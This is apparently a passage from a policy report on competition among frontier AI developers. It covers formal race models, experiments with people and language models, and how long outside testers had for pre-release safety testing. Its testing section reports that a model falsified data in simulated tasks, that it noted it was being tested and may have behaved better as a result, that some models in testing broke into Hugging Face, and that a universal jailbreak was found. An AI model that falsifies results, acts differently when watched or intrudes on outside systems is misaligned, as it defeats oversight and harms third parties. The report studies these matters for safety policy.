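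Dziuda's argument is strongest when there are many firms. A firm that leaves a ten-firm race hardly changes what the other nine do. But if one of two firms leaves, the other has no rival and can spend much more on safety, so the firm that left may face a much smaller chance of doom.

### What would make the firms more careful

The critical market size also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the chance of doom in a market with two developers and lower it in a market with ten. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those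 that remain.

Even with fewer competitors, developers would still have reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to hurry into three parts: wanting the reward sooner, not bearing the harm that falls on other people, and competing with rivals. A sole developer would face no competition, but it would still want its profits early and would not bear all the harm.

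The two main models disagree about what happens when one firm becomes more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that raises its safety above D/e loses to a less careful follower.

The difference comes largely from how speed affects who wins. Take two firms whose chances of winning equal their shares of total speed. If one halves its speed, the other's chance rises from 50% to 67%. Becoming 10% faster would now raise that chance by about 3% in relative terms, compared with 5% before, so the other firm has less reason to speed up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a follower that cuts safety enough to overtake a careful leader goes from certain defeat to certain victory. A promise to slow down is therefore more likely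 to work where small differences in speed do not decide the winner, provided that rivals believe the promise.

Bueno de Mesquita also thinks the model helps explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want it for selfish reasons.

### More than one winner

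Both models assume a single winner, but a developer that comes second might still do well. RAND, a policy research organization, describes the view that early leads in AGI will erode, as they have with other technologies, because rivals can invest and imitate. It also describes the view that AGI may be different enough for the leader to stay ahead permanently.

Enmity, e, can represent the share of the value that a developer expects to lose by coming second. If a runner-up keeps 80% of the value, e is 0.2, and any lead of 0.2 or more allows the leader to take full precautions. A developer that expects the winner to dominate permanently would set e close to 1, and the same lead would then allow only about a fifth of full precautions. Developers' beliefs about second place therefore matter as much as the size of the lead, and outsiders cannot observe those beliefs directly.

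*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a single winner. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps advancing its technology whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would stop if the other did, so the outcome depends on how well they can observe and trust each other over time.

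Developers can also earn money before anyone reaches AGI, as they do from their APIs. Naudé and Dimitri find that such an intermediate prize leads teams to invest more in research. This improves the quality of the eventual AGI but also makes it more likely that someone will build one.

Emery and colleagues also model a race in which the losers' precautions affect the chance of disaster, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' share of the risk grows. Losers tend to be the teams that take the fewest precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the precautions of the others. This version seems more realistic than one in which only the winner can cause harm, since a developer in third place can still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

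### Precautions that cost money instead of time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any increase in safety reduces a team's score. But a developer can sometimes give up revenue for safety instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers taking compute for safety research from customers rather than from capability research. The leader in the earlier pricing example sells $500 million of tokens a month. If it moved a tenth of the compute that serves customers to safety research, it would lose $50 million a month in sales, but its next model would not be delayed.

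This works for research that mainly needs compute. It doesn't help with testing a finished model, which takes time however many chips the developer has, or with work that needs the few researchers who would otherwise improve capability. A developer with large fixed bills may also be unable to give up the revenue.

Some precautions also make a model more useful. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggests that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. If the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down, no team gains by going below 0.3. At e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 can then choose s = 0.4, because a follower would have to go below 0.3 to beat it, which wouldn't make the follower any faster. If all safety effort slowed teams down, the leader could choose only 0.1.

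AI companies' spending on safety is hard to separate from their spending on product quality. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead these companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research into catastrophic risks. The free 0.3 may therefore consist mostly of protection against everyday failures.

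### If customers paid for safety

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no customers. Real customers may pay for safety, as Tsoy's travel agencies would, so a developer that cut too many corners would lose some income. But that loss would deter a follower from undercutting the leader on safety only if it were large compared with the prize.

Suppose that e is 1, the follower is 0.1 behind, and the leader chooses s = 0.3. The follower can win by cutting its safety from 1 to just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of the whole prize. But it loses what customers would have paid for the other 80% of its precautions. It will keep full precautions only if customers would pay at least a quarter of the prize's value for them, because 80% of a quarter is 20%. If AGI were worth $1 trillion to the winner, a quarter would be $250 billion over the course of the race, or about three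 years of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2026 rate.

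## Races over time: when rivals slow down and when they do not

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can change their pace from month to month and see at least some of what their rivals do. A developer can therefore slow down on the understanding that its rivals will too, and speed up again if they don't. But a developer that falls behind can also take risks to catch up.

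### A leader that waits for its rival

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the chance of a disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above it. As in their *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

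Until then, extra capability raises a firm's profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only reason to slow down is to avoid a disaster.

Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, then stops and waits. If the leader is exactly at the threshold, it advances only as fast as the threshold does. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance with it and face no danger.

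In this model, the leader lets its rival catch up so that the rival has a reason to be careful. Only the more capable firm creates danger, so a follower can race without adding to the risk until it catches up. After that, racing further would endanger its own profits.

### One race, step by step

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader advances at speed 0.5 and the follower at speed 1, so the gap of 0.10 closes in 0.2 units of time. Both firms are then at 0.30, still at the threshold, and continue together at speed 0.5.

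Whether this is good for the leader depends on what the follower does after catching up. The table gives the leader's total discounted profits as a multiple of its starting rate of profit.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader slows down, and both firms pace once they are level | 0.370 |
| The leader slows down, but the follower keeps racing and the leader joins it | 0.340 |
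| Both firms race from the start | 0.345 |

The leader gains about 7% by slowing down if the follower cooperates and loses about 1.5% if the follower does not. Slowing down is therefore better than racing if the leader puts the chance of cooperation above about 17%.

In this example, racing carries about a 6% chance of disaster by the time the follower would have caught up, and about an 80% chance by time 1. The leader can still prefer to race because it discounts the future so heavily that a dollar at time 1 is worth 5 cents today.

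A longer lead makes waiting less attractive, because the follower takes longer to catch up. In the next table, only the size of the lead varies, on the assumption that the follower would cooperate.

| Leader's advantage | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of slowing down | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.339 | 0.345 |

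With these numbers, the leader slows down if its lead is below about 0.29 and races if it is longer.

### How dangerous the race has to be

Pacing holds only if racing is dangerous enough. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9.

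If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. When the effective hazard is below this increase, the extra growth is worth the risk, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.

A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival, because the rival keeps advancing. Slowing down alone reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. When the effective hazard exceeds this, endless racing cannot be sustained, because a leader at the threshold would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

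Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last, because each firm's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. The example falls in this range, so the leader had to guess what the follower would do.

Faster safety progress lowers both limits. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.45. If the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it rises at 0.8 of racing speed, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing can no longer continue indefinitely. Safety research can therefore change what firms choose as well as how dangerous each choice is. But if the hazard starts at zero and climbs steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can continue indefinitely even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

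The firms also have to pause early enough. A model above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so a firm that stops bears the risk until safety catches up. If the leader is too far past the threshold, it prefers to keep racing.

Cooperation is not always safe. When the hazard is moderate and constant and the firms are patient enough, both can do better than under pacing by taking turns running ahead of the threshold. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because it will get a turn of its own later.

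### What hidden models do to cooperation

A firm can respond only to progress it can see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals know nothing about the model. A firm that secretly races during a lag of length L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react.

Suppose both firms are pacing, and each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. The numbers are the same as in the example, except that the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9.

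| Lag before rivals see a new model | Value of continuing to pace | Value of secretly racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.410 |

Pacing is sustainable up to a lag of about 0.61. Beyond that, a firm gains more from a secret lead than it loses in the race that follows its discovery. When the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is sustainable at any lag, because a firm would not want to race even in secret.

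Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers let an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. In their model, this would help only if rivals also learned what the evaluator found, because the prospect of rivals responding deters cheating. An evaluator that reported only to the developer or its board might make the AI models safer but would not shorten the lag.

The model has only two firms. With more, a leader would have to wait for several followers and trust all of them. In the model, safety also improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a firm cannot reach the threshold sooner by spending more on safety research. In reality, such spending might be an alternative to waiting.

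### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can earn profits indefinitely if they avoid a disaster. David Tan, a finance researcher, instead assumes that whoever deploys AGI first takes everything. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, he concludes that a larger shared disaster would not deter anyone. He writes mainly about states, but the argument would also apply to companies that expected a single winner.

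Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that a disaster would cause to each side. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

Both payoffs include the expected loss from a disaster, so D cancels out of the difference between them. That difference, πV − I, is the gain from going first.

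Suppose that V is 100, π is 80% and I is 20.

| Loss to each side from a disaster | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −20 | −80 | 60 |
| 1,000 | −140 | −200 | 60 |

When the loss from a disaster is 400, going first is better than going second if AGI is worth more than 25, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 125. The range between these values is Tan's suicide region. There, each side would prefer that nobody deployed but would rather deploy than let its rival do so, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model when the risk is high. If the loss rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 25 to 275, so with a worse disaster, more of the deployments that happen are ones the deployer expects to lose from.

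The loss cancels only because Tan assumes that a disaster is equally likely, and equally harmful to both sides, whoever deploys. If a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, its gain from going first rises from 60 to 100 when a disaster would mean a loss of 400, and to 160 when the loss would be 1,000. Fear of a disaster then makes the developer hurry, and Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If the developer instead thought its rival's AGI was safer, at 90%, it would gain only 20 by going first with a possible loss of 400. With a possible loss of 1,000, it would be better off by 40 if it let the rival go first.

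Tan's comparison also leaves out the possibility that both sides wait. In his model, π rises with time spent on safety research. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 400. If both sides waited until π reached 95%, and each then had an even chance of deploying first, each could expect 17.5, instead of −20 from deploying now. The size of the disaster would then matter a great deal, because it would determine how much they gained by waiting. They might still not wait, since each could gain by deploying just before the other, but this is a problem of trust and monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sometimes solve.

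Tan accepts that monitoring could help. If a leader could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy, it could safely take its time. But near the end of the race, the same information might make a follower rush out an unsafe system before the leader could finish.

He also suggests sharing the prize. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) uses the same payoffs to derive how large the runner-up's share must be to eliminate the suicide region. In the example, it must be at least 44% of the value of AGI, or 48% if the loss is 1,000, so a token payment would achieve little.

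### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to win

Tan's result depends on the assumption that winning is worth everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, allows for a smaller, less certain prize and estimates how much that prize adds to other reasons for speed.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the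 time.

Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a lab accepts it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates and π now the prize's share of the industry's value, a racing lab accepts the delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least

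Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is about 8.3%. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximize their joint profits, a cut of just 0.25% would justify a month's delay.

| Reason to hurry | Reduction in hazard needed, 75% risk | Reduction needed, 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting profits sooner | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Ignoring harm to the other labs | 0.50% | 0.50% |
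| Competing for the prize | 7.5% | about 1% |
| Total | about 8.3% | about 1.7% |

The risk in the column headings is the probability of catastrophe if the labs race. The contest looks overwhelmingly important at 75% partly because labs ignore harm to each other. A month's head start is worth 2.5% to a lab through the contest and 0.25% through earlier profits. The lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so a delay must reduce the hazard three times as much before the lab thinks it worthwhile.

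Gan shows the interaction by removing one force at a time.

| At 75% risk | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the harm their own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs do not compete for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

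Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already counted all the harm, removing the contest would close only the remaining 39%. Gan averages the two figures to get 65%, but this average falls to 44% when the risk is 25%.

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. These figures therefore do not measure how much real developers want to win. The 7.5% is what remains after accounting for discounting and ignored harm. It shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs knew the risk was 75% and still raced this fast. Labs that thought the risk was 25% would race just as fast in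 a much weaker contest.

If the risk is below about 12%, the assumed race does not arise, however strong the contest is. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although these estimates cover many possible futures and his figure applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

The model also predicts a limited benefit when one developer slows down alone. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But labs in this model cannot change their research shares later, so a careful lab cannot threaten to speed up again if its rivals don't slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing depends on each firm's ability to respond this way.

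In Gan's model, perfect openness would achieve as much as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear in full the danger its work posed to itself. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so they would still have some reason to race. The model also omits foreign rivals, who would see the published findings too.

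### People and language models in a race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best choice correctly. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave in a simple race. Their data cover 341 people, who played in pairs.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount, and the unsafe choice paid 1.4 more whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

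Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser kept the payments from each round.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize, runs a 10% risk and earns about 99 on average. But if both are unsafe in every round, they earn less than 7 each on average. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny advantage decides the winner, so players who both want a safe race may still make unsafe choices to get ahead of each other.

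Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models and compared their choices with the human data. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. An evolutionary model by Domingos and Han, in which successful strategies spread, predicts 99% unsafe choices at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People did not follow this pattern, and the comparison that Domingos and Han had planned in advance showed no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions.

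Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if the other player had just done so, or if they were behind. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task predicted almost nothing about their choices. These patterns suggest that caution depends more on the state of the race than on who is playing, and that the character of a developer's leaders is therefore a weak safeguard.

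The rules encourage players who are behind to take risks, though. A player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 more from each unsafe choice and faces no penalty for it. The players' own choices also determined who fell behind, so the experiment does not clearly show that falling behind caused the unsafe choices.

The language models differed far more from each other than from people on average.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
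|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model could make unsafe choices about as often as people on average and still play differently. People's choices varied widely at every risk level, while most models stuck to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33% unsafe choices, but it was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Telling a model that it represented a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

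Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model's moves therefore may not reflect a strategy, although the result may not hold for the stronger models in the table.

A laboratory game can isolate one influence, such as a rival's last move, which is nearly impossible to do with real companies. But its players know the rules, can see progress and compete for prizes too small to change their lives. A real company has a board, lawyers, customers and staff who disagree, and it can talk to its rivals. Above all, an unsafe choice in this game can cost the other player the prize and 0.4 of that round's payment, but it cannot cause a disaster that harms both players. The experiment therefore does not test how people respond to a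 shared disaster, which is central to all three formal models in this section.

### Does a short lead make the leader stop or hurry?

| Source | Effect of a short lead on the leader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Hurry | The follower can win by taking fewer precautions, so the leader can afford few |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Stop, if the hazard is high enough and the rival will cooperate | The leader gives up little, and the follower soon has a reason to be careful |
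| Tan | Hurry | The rival may deploy first and take everything |
| Gan | No answer | Labs set their speed once and cannot respond to a lead |
| Domingos and Han | Take more risks than with a long lead | Players made fewer unsafe choices the further ahead they were |

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh, mainly because they assume different things about what happens when the follower catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that overtakes the leader wins and the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning after they draw level, and a firm that has slowed down can speed up again.

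The API market of 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's race. Leads usually lasted weeks, developers kept most of their customers when a rival overtook them, and several made money at the same time. A leader in that market could let a rival catch up without losing everything, if it could see what the rival was building. If it expected the next few months of AI research to decide the winner permanently, it would be in Tan's race instead, and a short lead would be a reason to hurry.

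## Testing time before release, 2023 to 2026

A finished model earns nothing from customers until its release, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to shorten the final safety tests. Testing time is also one of the few precautions that outsiders can sometimes measure. Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI.

Before a release, the developer's staff and outside specialists check whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. They also try to defeat its safeguards, a practice known as red teaming. The developer usually reports the results in a document called a system card.

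### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Testers found dangerous capabilities two months into that work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which cites the same report. A one-week test might have missed them, although testers who know what to look for can probably find similar problems faster next time.

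GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a written policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" for risk until it had brought the score back down. Three anonymous people told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the safety team felt pressed to rush the risk tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers completed them in a single week.

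A representative of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week was enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. OpenAI's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests revealed anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. To prepare, the team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

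OpenAI spent money to run the tests faster, but this helped less with analyzing the results. It warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time for that analysis.

The widely reported week of testing was only part of GPT-4o's testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued testing until late June. OpenAI therefore published the card at least six weeks after the launch, too late for anyone to use it to question the tests beforehand.

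### Days for later models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers of the o3 model expected to have less than a week. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person familiar with the o3 tests told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

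OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI and its critics therefore agreed that testing had become shorter, but disagreed about why and whether it was still good enough.

According to the report, OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for example on biological data. These tests are expensive because they need special datasets and outside experts. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result of this kind for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that there is no standard requirement to run such tests. The missing results are harder to explain by automation, because a faster test would still have produced a result.

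### How long outside testers had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers had published by April 2026. The compiler used an AI model for the research and checked only some of its findings, so individual entries may be wrong. The table adds GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, SecureBio specializes in biological risks, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

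| Release | Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | about a week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | METR | about 3 weeks |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
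| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about one week to three and then fell to two, so these figures do not show a steady decline. METR had three weeks with o3, which other testers had for only days. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank over the winter of 2025–26, but three releases are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic gave outside testers no more time than OpenAI did, despite its reputation for caution.

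Nearly all the testing periods are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received its first version of the model 20 business days before release, although METR's own work took only three weeks.

miclchen found that developers often mention outside tests without saying how long they lasted. The only Google model on the list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, which outside groups had for "a number of weeks". OpenAI describes UK AISI's alignment tests of Astra but doesn't say how long they took. A developer that allowed very little time has a reason not to publish the figure, so the published periods may be longer than the typical one. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Post that outsiders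 have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies.

### The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic once postponed a release to run more tests. In mid-February 2025, senior members of its safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing out their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Amodei was also closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

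Infobae, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. Anthropic's written safety policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If Anthropic could not add them at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone it. After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to wait painful.

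The direct cost of the delay was probably small. By April Anthropic expected $2 billion of revenue a year, or about $38 million a week, and was earning less than that in February. Most customers would have kept paying for its older models during the delay. Anthropic was presumably more worried that a rival's launch would win over customers or investors first.

Anthropic's extra tests took about as long as the GPT-4o tests that OpenAI's staff complained about. Anthropic moved its release date to make room for its tests, while OpenAI kept its date and was prepared to release a different model. OpenAI's fallback was a real precaution, but it would have helped only if testers could recognize a problem within the week.

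Bloomberg's account relies partly on Amodei's own description and covers one short delay that ended with good test results. It shows that competition does not always decide the release date, but not whether Anthropic would have waited for months if the tests had gone badly.

### Why counting days can mislead

Automated tests can cover many cases in a short time. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once. OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models. Nobody could have read all the results in a few days, but OpenAI used another model to check them for serious misbehavior. That model flagged 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

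Even with more runs, Apollo could not tell what its results meant. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, so it might have behaved better than it would in real use. Apollo concluded that, with so little time, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way. It had earlier refused to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed a long time to design the experiments it wanted, which is the kind of work where automation saves the least time.

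Testers' access to a model matters as much as the time they have. UK AISI needed only six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method of getting past its safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly check the final safeguards. An extra month would not have helped without access to the right version. Similarly, Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5.

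Testing can also start before the model is finished. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5. A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that testing unfinished versions was bad practice. OpenAI said the tested versions were almost identical to the final models. If OpenAI was right, counting only the days between the final version and the launch underestimates how much testing took place. Inviting testers earlier gives them more time, but the model they test may differ more from the one the developer releases.

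A model can do harm before its release. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a longer testing period under the same conditions might have led to more harm. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its controls and required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. The number of days outsiders had to test a model before launch does not reflect these checks.

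### Rivalry or better tools?

Testing time can fall because tests get faster or because delay gets more expensive. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and releasing it with the flaw would cost the developer $1 billion. Each week of testing halves the chance that the flaw goes unnoticed, and fixing it costs nothing. The first week then saves $100 million on average, the second $50 million, the third $25 million and the fourth $12.5 million. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the developer will test for three weeks.

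Now suppose better tools let testers do two weeks' work in one, or closer rivals raise the cost of a week's delay to $60 million, which is about the value of a week's lead in the earlier pricing example.

| What changes | Weeks of testing | Chance of releasing the model with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.5% |
| Better tools | 2 | 1.25% |
| Closer rivals | 1 | 10% |
| Both | 1 | 5% |

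Better tools shorten testing and halve the risk, while closer rivals shorten it further and quadruple the risk. If both happen, the developer can truthfully say that its tests are twice as fast, although the risk has doubled. OpenAI's explanation and its critics' could therefore both be right.

The best evidence on whether better tools or competition shortened OpenAI's testing would be a list of the tests it ran on each model and the hours each took. Better tools would be a good explanation if OpenAI ran the same tests in less time, but if it dropped the slow ones, something else must have made it hurry. The dates of its decisions would help to show whether that was competition. If OpenAI repeatedly cut a testing period after a rival announced a launch, and left other periods alone, efficiency would be a poor explanation. It would also be a poor explanation if OpenAI refused to give outside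 testers more time when they asked, since OpenAI's own tools do little to speed up an outsider's work.

The public evidence is much less specific. The Financial Times's sources named competitors, but the published accounts do not connect a cut in testing to a particular launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but the rush could have come from ordinary commercial impatience. A clearer example of a response to a competitor comes from OpenAI's research. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI staff tried to solve a famous mathematical problem with a new model after seeing rumors that Anthropic had already done so.

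In September 2026 Altman and Amodei both promised to give outside evaluators early access to their systems. If both companies now give evaluators more time, that would suggest each had kept testing short partly because of the other. But the incidents of that summer also gave both companies a reason to test longer, whatever their rivals did.

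## Anthropic's pause pledge and why it came to depend on a lead

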